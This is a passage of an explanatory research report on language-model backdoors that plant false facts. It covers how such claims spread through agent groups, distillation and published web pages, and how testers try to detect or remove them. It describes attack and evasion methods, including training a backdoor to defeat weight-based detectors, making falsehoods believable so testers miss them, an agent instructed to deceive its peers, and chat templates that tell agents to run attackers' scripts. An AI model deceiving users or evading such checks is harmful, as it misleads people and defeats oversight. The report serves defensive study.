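Across all eight models, false training raised the share of planted picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

The rules of the game explain part of the gap. Only four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the planted one, and the planted card can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it, or two with a tie-break. In the smallest Qwen model, a single such answer favoured the planted capital 42.4 per cent of the time. If the four answers were independent, at least three would favour it in

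4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 21 per cent

of games. That is close to the observed 21.3 per cent, although the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards. At 90 per cent per answer, the same formula gives 95 per cent, so a decision that combines several answers weakens a slight tendency but strengthens a firm one. Most of the gap arises earlier. This model always preferred the planted capital in direct questions, but did so less than half the time when the question was whether the capital was one of four cities.

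The gap might be smaller if the claim were planted more carefully. The sentences about capitals were short and repetitive, whereas Slocum and colleagues got their best results with varied documents.

Training on the false claim also caused errors with no obvious connection to it. Gemma 2 picked the right card 26 percentage points less often, but picked the planted card only 10 points more often. A third city can be the closest match when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the planted one. Someone who searched the decisions for the planted city would therefore miss more than half of the added errors.

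A false claim can have an effect even when the model answers the direct question correctly. With half as many false sentences, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the right card to the planted one.

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair a Qwen model by training it on the true capitals. In one version, the earlier training had replaced the true sentences with false ones. After the repair, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons, but it picked the right card in only 10.8 per cent of games, compared with 12.5 per cent for random picks and 88.4 per cent for control models with the same extra training. But the repaired models picked the planted card in only 25 of 825 games. The repair had removed nearly all of the planted claim's influence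 but left the models unable to answer the yes-or-no questions reliably.

In another version, the false sentences appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, and the repaired models picked the right card 82.7 per cent of the time. This version is closer to what an outsider could do on the web, where adding false pages is easier than removing true ones.

### The story without the number

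Real misinformation usually contains several details, and a model can learn some without the others. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them faced charges for deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained three copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, three on corrected versions of the posts and three on neutral text. They asked each model 12 questions about the fires. The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The three models trained on the false posts produced the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers, so the true rate could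 be well above or below 15 in 36.

Ten of the 12 questions did not mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 false answers. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a checker who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that combined the correct number, 24, with the words "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58 per cent of answers. When the passages gave the wrong number, 183, but described the charges correctly, no answers contained such claims, although the models often repeated the wrong number.

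The researchers also asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether the answer was above 50 or 100. The true figure is below both. By the end of training, the models trained on false posts had almost stopped saying 183, but their answers still gave the wrong result in 86 of 96 checks. The neutral models, which had never seen the posts, were wrong in 68, so much of this error came from the model's existing tendencies. Corrected posts reduced the number of wrong results to 48.

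These falsehoods had no trigger. For a triggered claim, a tester would also have to try both the direct question and the later task with and without the trigger.

### From one agent to others

In a group of agents that run on different models, a backdoor in one model can expose the other agents to a false claim. For example, if a question about battery suppliers activates the backdoor, the other agents read the false claim in that model's message.

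The first large test of this kind of spread used an edited model with no backdoor trigger. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one agent to argue persuasively, then edited its weights to insert a false fact. The agent joined a chat with four unmodified agents, and the group had to discuss that fact. After three rounds, 22 to 51 per cent of the other agents' answers gave the false version, depending on the model and the dataset. The rate was lower in larger groups. In tests on one model, it fell from 46 per cent with one unmodified agent to 29 per cent with nine.

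The false claim also affected agents' answers after the chat ended. Ju and colleagues had agents save the conversations and search them later when answering questions alone. Only one of 1,000 saved conversations concerned the fact in question, but 18.5 to 50.7 per cent of the answers were still false. The agents were Vicuna, Llama 3 and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all much weaker than current systems.

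Stronger models have had similar problems. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested groups of five agents running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Each agent saw some of an object's movements, and together they saw enough to work out where it ended up. When all five were honest, most of the group found the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs. When the researchers told one agent with key evidence to deceive the others, the figure fell to 14.2 per cent.

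In a further test with GPT-5.5, the deceiver made one false statement and left before the discussion, but it still misled the other four agents. They reached a correct majority in 37 of 120 puzzles, compared with 93 when the departing agent had given no information. About 70 per cent of the agents that referred to the false statement also endorsed it. A backdoored agent could likewise cause lasting harm by answering one triggered question.

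A false claim about a company would probably spread less easily than the claims in these puzzles did. The agents had no outside source to consult, but an agent with a search tool could look up what Dunmarrow makes. Yan, Yue and colleagues also set the models' reasoning effort to low or none.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how misinformation spreads when no agent is deliberately deceptive. They gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a group, had the group discuss a question, and compared the result with a vote among three agents that had seen the same material but did not talk. With one misinformed agent, discussion never did significantly better than the vote, and it did worse on moral questions because the misinformed agent persuaded others that would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or all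 three agents had read the false passage, discussion often improved accuracy, by up to 24 points over the vote.

That benefit, like the protection an aggregator gave the trading agents, may not extend to a group whose agents all run on the same backdoored model. Becker and colleagues put the false passage in the agents' input, so the models' stored knowledge could still contradict it. A backdoor puts the falsehood in the weights, and the agents keep repeating the trigger as they talk.

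### From one model's answers to another model

Developers often train a small, cheap model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. In the simplest form, the developer fine-tunes the student on the teacher's written answers to a list of questions. In another form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which requires more access to the teacher.

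Suppose a developer trains a student model on a teacher's answers to 50,000 questions, of which 0.2 per cent are about battery suppliers. If the teacher's backdoor works 90 per cent of the time, the training data will contain 90 false answers, each paired with a question that should trigger the claim. A similar number was enough to plant the McDonald's claim in Llama, though among far fewer clean pairs. If the trigger were a rare string, it would almost certainly appear in none of the 50,000 questions, and the training data would contain no false answers. The semantic trigger also leaves more evidence, because a reviewer who searched the training data for Dunmarrow would find all 90 answers.

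Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, come closest to testing such a case. They poisoned 25 of a teacher model's 10,000 training examples so that it would advertise an invented shop when summarising product reviews. The teacher advertised the shop in 69.4 per cent of its review summaries, and a smaller student model trained on its answers did so in 76.9 per cent. The task itself acted as the trigger, and neither model advertised the shop in other tasks.

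Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as amplification, but the rates varied by 7 to 10 percentage points between runs, so the difference could be chance. Distillation did multiply the poisoned examples. At the teacher's rate, about 350 of the 500 review summaries in the student's training data would have contained the advertisement, about 14 times the 25 examples the attacker placed in the teacher's training data.

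The behaviour can also affect a wider range of tasks after it passes from teacher to student. In a second attack, meant to affect as many tasks as possible, advertisements appeared in 5.6 per cent of the teacher's answers to unfamiliar tasks and 33.4 per cent of the student's. A false claim confined to one subject in the teacher might therefore spread to other subjects in the student, although the single-task attack showed no such spread.

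Backdoors with rare triggers have mostly failed to pass from teacher to student in distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models that complied with harmful requests when triggered. The attacks succeeded 10 to 93 per cent of the time on the teachers, but less than 6 per cent of the time on every student. The trigger words appeared in about 1 per cent or less of the training questions. One attack was a version of virtual prompt injection about OpenAI, and its success rate fell from 19 per cent in the teacher to 5 per cent in the student. Using a subject as the trigger therefore gives an attacker no advantage if the student's training questions rarely touch on that subject.

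A student model can inherit more of a backdoor from its teacher's probabilities than from its teacher's written output. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used teachers that refused nearly every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written output refused 1.7 per cent of triggered requests on average, slightly less than models with no distillation. Students trained on the probabilities refused 20.5 per cent on average, and 85.5 per cent in the most extreme case, which used a trigger designed to survive distillation.

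A teacher model's probabilities contain traces of a backdoor that may not appear in its written answers. Suppose the teacher gives the name Dunmarrow a probability of 0.1 per cent whenever it lists companies, while a clean model would give it almost zero. If each list has one chance to include the name, it would appear in about three of 3,000 written lists. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities would learn from the raised value in all 3,000.

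In the same study, knowledge that did not depend on a trigger passed easily through written answers. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher model on examples from a multiple-choice test. A student model that saw only the teacher's answers to unrelated questions then improved from 50 to 57 per cent on that test. A false claim that needs no trigger might therefore pass to a student more easily than one that does, although nobody planted a false fact in these experiments.

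Some traits can pass from one model to another through unrelated text. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recount that Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls, had it write number sequences and trained a student model on them. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that they found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

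Dubiński and colleagues then tested a backdoor. Their teachers answered in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The team trained three students on the teachers' probabilities for number sequences, data that contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with a female name from the teachers' training data (15 to 39 per cent for individual students) and for none with a male name, so they had acquired both the backdoor and its trigger.

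The backdoor also passed through the written numbers alone, but only after millions of examples. With 4.5 million sequences, the student's rate peaked at 17 per cent and ended at 8.5 per cent. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 sequences, so their near-zero results for written output don't show that a larger dataset would be safe.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which would limit the danger to models built on the same base as the poisoned one. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the two models need not share initial weights, training text or architecture. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned training data that affected students regardless of which model had written it. The poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, including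 one in which another model paraphrased every example, and it could plant behaviour triggered by a password. A developer who removes all mention of Dunmarrow from a teacher's answers may therefore still pass on part of the backdoor.

### From an answer to the public web

A false claim can also reach other models through publication. Suppose the buyer posts the assistant's list of battery suppliers on a trade blog. Readers see Dunmarrow on the list without having asked a model anything, and an assistant with web search may find the page when someone asks what Dunmarrow makes. The backdoored model would have answered that question correctly. Publication also makes the claim easier to catch, since anyone who knows the company can see the error.

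No study appears to have followed a triggered claim from the first answer through published text to other models and decisions. Tian and Rizoiu list as future work the spread of misinformation from one model's output to another's behaviour. The rates in the following example are therefore assumptions.

The assistant receives 200 questions about battery suppliers a day, or 6,000 in a month, and the backdoor works on 90 per cent of them. Users publish 1 per cent of the 5,400 false answers and fail to notice the error in half of those, which leaves 27 false pages. While it is online, each page turns up in 200 answers by other assistants, and a quarter of these repeat the claim. (As a rough guide, a relevant false passage lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 points in the experiments by Becker and colleagues.) Users publish and check these answers at the same rates as before, so each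 false page leads to

r = 200 × 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25

new ones. Those pages lead to more in turn, and the total is 27 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 27/(1 − r), or 36 pages. The table changes one rate at a time.

| Change | First pages | New pages per page (r) | Total pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.25 | 36 |
| Backdoor works on 100% of questions, not 90% | 30 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Each page turns up in 400 answers, not 200 | 27 | 0.5 | 54 |
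| Users publish 2% of answers, not 1% | 54 | 0.5 | 108 |
| Users miss 10% of the errors, not 50% | 5.4 | 0.05 | 6 |

Researchers measure the attack success rate most carefully, but it has the least effect on the total because it is already close to its maximum. The most important rate is the share of false answers that people publish without correcting them, which determines both how many pages the backdoored model produces and how many more each page leads to (r). If users published 4 per cent of the false answers uncorrected, r would reach 1, and the claim would keep spreading even after someone had removed the backdoor.

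Dunmarrow is so obscure that even this seemingly small total could be enough to influence a later model trained on web text. That model would then repeat the claim without any trigger.

### Where correction works

Checking an answer before publishing it is the most effective correction in this example. It prevents the first pages as well as the later ones, which is why the last row of the table falls so far.

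Warning the assistants that read those pages would help less. Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that their material might be unreliable, which recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the agents voted and did no significant harm when the material was true. But if such a warning halved the share of answers that repeat the claim, the total would fall only from 36 pages to 31, because the first 27 would already be online.

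Adding more agents to a discussion can prevent a false consensus without producing the right answer. When Yan, Yue and colleagues added three observers with no evidence of their own, wrong majorities fell by 90 per cent, but correct majorities also became less common. Preventing a false consensus would still help a buyer who can postpone an order until someone has checked the supplier.

Deleting the pages doesn't remove a claim that a model has already learned from them, and further training on other subjects may not remove it either. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the number of planted answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after more training that left out the affected countries. Training on the true capitals did suppress the planted answers.

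Correcting the pages also doesn't remove the backdoor from the model that started the chain. Unless the model's owner removes it, another month of questions will produce another 27 false pages.

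## Can the backdoor be found or removed?

A tester can find a backdoor with a semantic trigger by asking about the right subject, but has to know the true answer to recognise the false one. Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is harder. Li and colleagues tried four defences on the McDonald's claim, and even with the best one, the claim still appeared in 69 per cent of triggered answers. Newer methods have done much better, though on other kinds of backdoor.

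### Testing with questions

Suppose a share q of the questions people ask contains the trigger, and a tester picks n questions at random. The probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to an assistant that answers 100,000 questions a day.

| Share of questions with the trigger | Triggered questions | Chance that 300 test questions include one | Test questions needed for a 95% chance |
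|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 a day | 95% | 299 |
| 0.2% (battery suppliers) | 200 a day | 45% | About 1,500 |
| One in a million | One every ten days | 0.03% | About 3 million |

An attacker therefore has to trade reach against secrecy. A backdoor triggered by a subject that comes up in 1 per cent of questions reaches 1,000 people a day, but a test of a few hundred questions will probably trigger it. A backdoor triggered by a rare string is almost impossible to find by chance, but it reaches hardly anyone by itself.

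The tester also has to notice that the answer is wrong. If the backdoor works on a fraction a of triggered questions, and the tester recognises a fraction d of the false answers, then q in the formula becomes q × a × d. With q at 1 per cent, a at 90 per cent and d at 10 per cent, 300 questions have only a 24 per cent chance of exposing the backdoor. Making the falsehoods more believable can therefore protect the attacker as effectively as making the trigger rarer, without reducing the number of victims.

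Backdoors are easier to find when they respond to more than the exact trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive to partial triggers, and part of a rare string may itself be rare, so this sensitivity helps a systematic search more than random testing.

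A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned examples. In the recommendation task, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which prompts were poisoned. It caught nearly all the prompts with an odd word and 40 to 70 per cent of those with an added phrase or several markers, but as few as 5 to 8 per cent of AutoBackdoor's. Reading the answers might work better, because in the McDonald's experiment with 200 poisoned pairs, one training answer in six named a fast-food chain in reply to a question about AI companies.

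### Four defences against the McDonald's claim

Li and colleagues tested the defences on Llama after training it with 200 poisoned pairs. The table gives attack success rates for the McDonald's claim.

| Defence | AutoBackdoor's trigger | The four hand-made triggers | Clean performance with AutoBackdoor (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98–100% | 7.16 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69% | 74–79% | 7.13 |
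| Pruning | 79% | 73–89% | 6.81 |
| CleanGen | 90% | 71–96% | 7.16 |
| CROW | 93% | 64–84% | 6.27 |

Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on ordinary questions with good answers. The backdoored model already answers such questions well, and few of them are likely to contain the trigger. The training therefore has little direct effect on the false claim, although it may weaken it by chance.

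Pruning zeroes the weights that seem to matter least, in the hope that the backdoor depends on weights that ordinary answers hardly use. This might work against a backdoor in which an odd string triggers a fixed output. But a model probably uses much the same weights to write a list of companies whether or not the list includes McDonald's.

CleanGen checks each token as the model generates it, without changing the weights. If the model assigns a token a much higher probability than a second, supposedly clean model does, CleanGen replaces it. This should work well against the McDonald's claim, because a clean model would almost never put that name in a list of AI companies, so the 90 per cent figure is surprising. One possible reason is that the trigger stays in the input, so the model can return to the claim a few words later.

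CROW assumes that a trigger makes a model's activations change abruptly from one layer to the next, so it trains the model to keep these changes smooth. Li and colleagues speculate that a natural question with a fluent answer causes no abrupt change, which would leave CROW with nothing to correct. CROW also damaged ordinary answers the most.

Li and colleagues conclude that AutoBackdoor's backdoors are harder to remove than hand-made ones. For the McDonald's claim, their figures support this only against one defence, CROW. After clean fine-tuning, AutoBackdoor's trigger had the lowest success rate of the five tested. With about 50 test questions, that rate has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points, so the differences between triggers may be due to chance. None of the four defences brought any trigger's success rate below 64 per cent, which is a more reliable result.

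### Which clean examples remove a backdoor

Training a model on clean examples can remove a backdoor almost completely if the examples contain the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, then trained the models on 200 examples that paired a known trigger with refusals. That trigger's success rate fell from 73–84 per cent to at most 3 per cent. When they trained backdoored Llama models on refusals without the trigger, the success rate fell from 84 to 58 per cent if the trigger was a random string, from 93 to 88 if it was a writing style and from 78 to 24 if it was a sentence structure.

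Only correct answers to triggered questions contradict the poisoned examples. The earlier successes also used data close to the inputs that the backdoors affected, namely clean Python examples and honest paper reviews. But in the study that used 250 poisoned documents, general clean text weakened a language-switching backdoor only slowly.

An owner who discovers that a model gives false answers about battery suppliers could write a few hundred correct answers on the subject and train the model on them. This would probably work, but none of the four defences that Li and colleagues compared used such answers, so nobody has shown that it works for the McDonald's claim.

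Training a model against a wrongly guessed trigger could make the backdoor harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, made backdoors harder to detect. If a backdoor covers all questions about batteries but the owner corrects only answers about "leading battery suppliers", the model could learn that phrase as an exception. It would then appear repaired when tested with the same phrase, while other questions about batteries would still trigger the backdoor.

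### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

Iwahana and colleagues' method, published in June 2026, does not require the defender to guess the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor, called a dummy, that has the same kind of effect as the suspected one but uses a trigger the defender has chosen. The defender then trains the model to respond properly to the dummy trigger. Because different triggers for the same behaviour affect a model's later layers similarly, removing the dummy may also disable the unknown backdoor.

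The treatment was tested on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The unknown backdoors worked on 55 to 93 per cent of 99 harmful requests before the treatment and on 0 to 7 per cent afterwards. In Llama, they still worked on 71 to 92 per cent of requests after pruning and on 76 to 91 per cent after CROW. The treatment was also effective when a model had three unknown backdoors at once.

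Iwahana and colleagues report that the treatment causes no substantial loss of quality. This holds for Llama and Qwen, but already poisoned Mistral models' scores for ordinary answers fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 after treatment.

The main limitation is that the defender must know what kind of effect the unknown backdoor has. A dummy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. For injected hallucinations, "the same kind of effect" is hard to define. Backdoors for harmful requests all have to overcome the model's tendency to refuse, but a false claim about Dunmarrow Mills and one about a drug might have nothing comparable in common. The defender would then need a dummy for every possible claim. Iwahana and colleagues' main tests did not include false facts or triggers defined by subject, and they did not test an attacker who had prepared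 for the method.

### Finding a trigger from what the model has memorised

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, looks for triggers in models whose weights are available. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it generate text. It does this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, then collects pieces of text that recur in the outputs. In a test on 12 backdoored models, the training examples that the outputs matched most closely and most often all contained the trigger.

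The scanner then puts each recurring piece before ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger should make the output more predictable and very different from the normal output. It should also change the model's attention, with the tokens of the ordinary prompt attending only weakly to those of the trigger. According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

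Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A false claim that the model can word in many ways would be harder to find. The attention test also assumes that the trigger is separate from the question, but in "Which companies lead the field of AI?", the trigger is most of the question.

Memorised text could still expose a semantic backdoor. If the model produced a poisoned answer describing McDonald's as an AI company, a reader could spot the false claim without identifying the trigger. But models may memorise such examples less strongly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

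### Finding the subject instead of the phrase

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, published in September 2026, seems better suited to semantic triggers. The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to activate the backdoor, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations still differ.

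In one test, the backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which matched the trigger exactly. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. A tester who knew nothing about the backdoor could have used these scores to decide which subjects to investigate.

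This would make testing with questions much more efficient. A tester could ask 20 questions about each of the ten highest-ranked subjects, instead of 1,500 drawn at random, and check the answers carefully. But the set of prompts has to include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately added a few such groups, so a tester using a general collection may get worse results.

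They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their figures show a more gradual trade-off. At one setting, the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st out of 518. An attacker might well accept that, because a false claim that appears in half the answers on a subject can still mislead many people.

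A high score also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. If a company had honestly fine-tuned a model on battery manuals, questions about batteries could stand out in the same way. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell deliberate changes from other effects of training when they compare a finished model with its base. All the models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the planted behaviours was a specific false fact.

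If testers know the false claim, they can search for the conditions that produce it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for semantic triggers, searching for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known bad action. They recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

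### Reading the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, finds a trigger without running the suspect model. It compares the suspect's early layers with those of the original model and scores how strongly the changes affect each token. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar measures how far each token's score is from its average in several clean fine-tuned models. The token that stands out most should be part of the trigger.

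In two small models, this method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of about 50,000 for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It also worked in 12 of 14 cases where the attacker had left the early layers unchanged.

Khilar then found two ways to defeat the method. In one, the attacker leaves more layers unchanged during training and then adds misleading changes to them. The method identified none of 16 triggers after this attack. In the other, the attacker adds the method's score to the training loss as a penalty. The backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change, but the method no longer found the trigger. An attacker who knows how a defender will inspect the weights can therefore train the model to avoid detection.

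The method looks for individual tokens, so it is unlikely to work as well when the trigger is a subject that people can describe in many ways. Finding the trigger also doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the inspected weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

Weight checks may not carry over to larger models. Lelle tested a simpler check on adapters, based on how much the size of the weight changes varied between parts of the model. It separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was only 0.65, because random differences between training runs affected the measure more than the poison did. In its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), quoted by Khilar, a US government research programme likewise concludes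 that weight analysis works best on smaller models and degrades on large, complex ones.

Lelle had more success with a test that ran the adapters. It put a range of phrases before the messages and checked whether any changed the adapter's verdict unusually often. Its AUROC was 1.00 when some phrases resembled the trigger and about 0.92 when none did, and its threshold also worked for the larger model. However, one of its two measures failed completely when the trigger was made of everyday words. These adapters gave one-word labels, so a tester could recognise a wrong answer automatically. Recognising a false fact automatically is much harder.

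### Looking for the planted claim

A tester can also look for the false claim itself rather than the trigger. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The backdoors in the study make a model name the wrong object, such as a dog, when a trigger is present. Training on many such examples also makes the model slightly more inclined to say "dog" in general, but the image normally keeps it from doing so.

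HalluProbe adds noise to an image to weaken its influence on the model's description, and amplifies the words that become more likely. This made one backdoored model describe a skier and a tennis player as dogs. The method repeats the process for 100 images and collects the words that appear only in the distorted descriptions. The attacker's target keeps recurring among these words if the model has a backdoor, whereas the words vary in a clean model. The score is the gap between the shares of the two most common words. If "dog" makes up 6 per cent of the collected words and the next most common makes up 2 per cent, the score is 0.04, above the threshold of 0.023.

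Guo and colleagues tested HalluProbe on three models with six attacks each. In each of the 18 combinations, it correctly classified 87.5 to 97.9 per cent of 24 poisoned and 24 clean models. They set the threshold using separate models with a known backdoor. Their figures imply one or two false alarms among the 24 clean models each time, or 4 to 8 per cent. If one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scan of 1,000 models would wrongly flag about 40 to 80. The method is therefore more useful for choosing models to investigate than for rejecting them.

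No one appears to have adapted HalluProbe to text-only models. These models have no image to obscure, and a little-known company's name may not appear in answers on unrelated subjects. But a tester could use the same idea by asking a model to list companies in many industries and counting how often each name appears. If Dunmarrow Mills appeared among car makers, banks and software firms, the tester would have found the target without using the trigger. This would work only if the backdoor also affected answers outside its subject.

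The consistency that defeats semantic entropy gives the target away here, because the same word should not keep appearing in descriptions of unrelated images.

### What theory rules out

Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than chance.

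*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 method by Goldwasser and colleagues for hiding a backdoor in any model from testers who can question it but can't see its weights. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

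Kalavasis and colleagues extend this to testers who can inspect all the weights, under stronger assumptions. They assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also assume that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient test can tell apart scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. The developer must also routinely scramble models this way before release, for instance to protect trade secrets. For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

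These results don't apply to backdoors with common semantic triggers. The backdoors they describe stay hidden because nobody can activate them without the key, whereas an attacker who uses a semantic trigger wants ordinary people to activate it. If 1 per cent of questions contain the trigger, a tester who asks 300 questions and knows the true answers will probably find the backdoor, whatever cryptography the attacker has used.

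The proofs also assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that data poisoning is more limited, because the model must learn the trigger from examples. A trigger too complex to reconstruct should also be too complex to learn that way. An outsider who plants web pages therefore probably can't create an undetectable backdoor, but a dishonest supplier of finished models might one day be able to.

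### Checks that don't depend on the trigger

An owner can compare the suspect model's answers with those of a model from a different developer. Suppose the two models answer the same 5,000 questions and their answers differ on 500 because of ordinary errors and matters of opinion. If 0.2 per cent of the questions are about battery suppliers and the backdoor works 90 per cent of the time, it adds nine differences. A reviewer who read all 509 in order might miss the pattern. Sorting them by the names in the answers would show that Dunmarrow appears nine times in the suspect model's answers and never in the other's.

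The owner can also run this comparison while the assistant is in use. It then covers the questions people ask, including any with triggers that no tester thought of, but it requires running a second model.

The two models need separate origins. Two assistants with different names could repeat the same falsehood if they were built on the same poisoned base model, as could a student model and the teacher it learned from. Even unrelated developers may have trained their models on the same false web page.

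Checking a claim against a source avoids this problem if the source is independent of the models. A buyer can read Dunmarrow's annual report before placing an order, and a pharmacist can look up a dose in an official reference work. The knowledge-graph screen for medical answers automates this kind of check. The person or program doing the check should choose the source, because a backdoored assistant might cite a page that repeats its claim. Checking every sentence would take too long, so these checks make most sense for claims that affect money or health.

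Records of where a model came from can prevent some attacks and make others easier to repair. A developer can publish a model file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Comparing hashes would have shown that PoisonGPT was not the model EleutherAI had released. But a matching hash doesn't rule out poisoned training data, because it proves only that the file is the developer's own.

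Once someone has found a false claim, a developer with records of the training data can search the data for Dunmarrow, identify who supplied the poisoned examples and list the other models trained on them. If the developer has also kept earlier copies of the weights, the surest repair is to return to the last copy not trained on those examples and repeat the later training without them.

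## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

As of December 2026, no deployed model is publicly known to have stated an attacker's false fact only when a trigger was present. Attackers have put triggers into publicly downloadable models, but those triggers made the models output commands, not false facts. Chatbots used by millions of people have also repeated planted falsehoods, but the people responsible planted them by publishing web pages, without a backdoor.

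### The closest cases

In November 2026 a security researcher named Düzgün reported finding malicious models in five of 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, according to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The attackers had hidden instructions in the chat template, text supplied with a model that determines how software formats a conversation before the model reads it. Two of the models began every answer with a command that would install password-stealing software if the user ran it.

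The other three targeted AI agents and had a trigger. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reported that when the user's message contained certain words, the template gave the agent a fake system instruction to download and run the attackers' script. This resembles a backdoor, but it works by supplying text while the model runs. Anyone who opened the template could read the instruction, and replacing the template would remove it.

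Two other surveys of chat templates had different results. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, examined about 156,000 models listed in January 2026 and called malicious templates a "plausible but currently unexploited risk". *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 models, found 24 dangerous templates, four of which changed the model's output under certain conditions. One of the four inserted a link and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions. That model had "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. Neither survey examined the weights, so they could not have found a backdoor like AutoBackdoor's.

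Researchers have released models with either a trigger or a planted falsehood in the weights. Gaperon-8B has a trigger, a Latin phrase that only switches the output to French. PoisonGPT had a planted falsehood but no separate trigger, and people downloaded it over 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'*.

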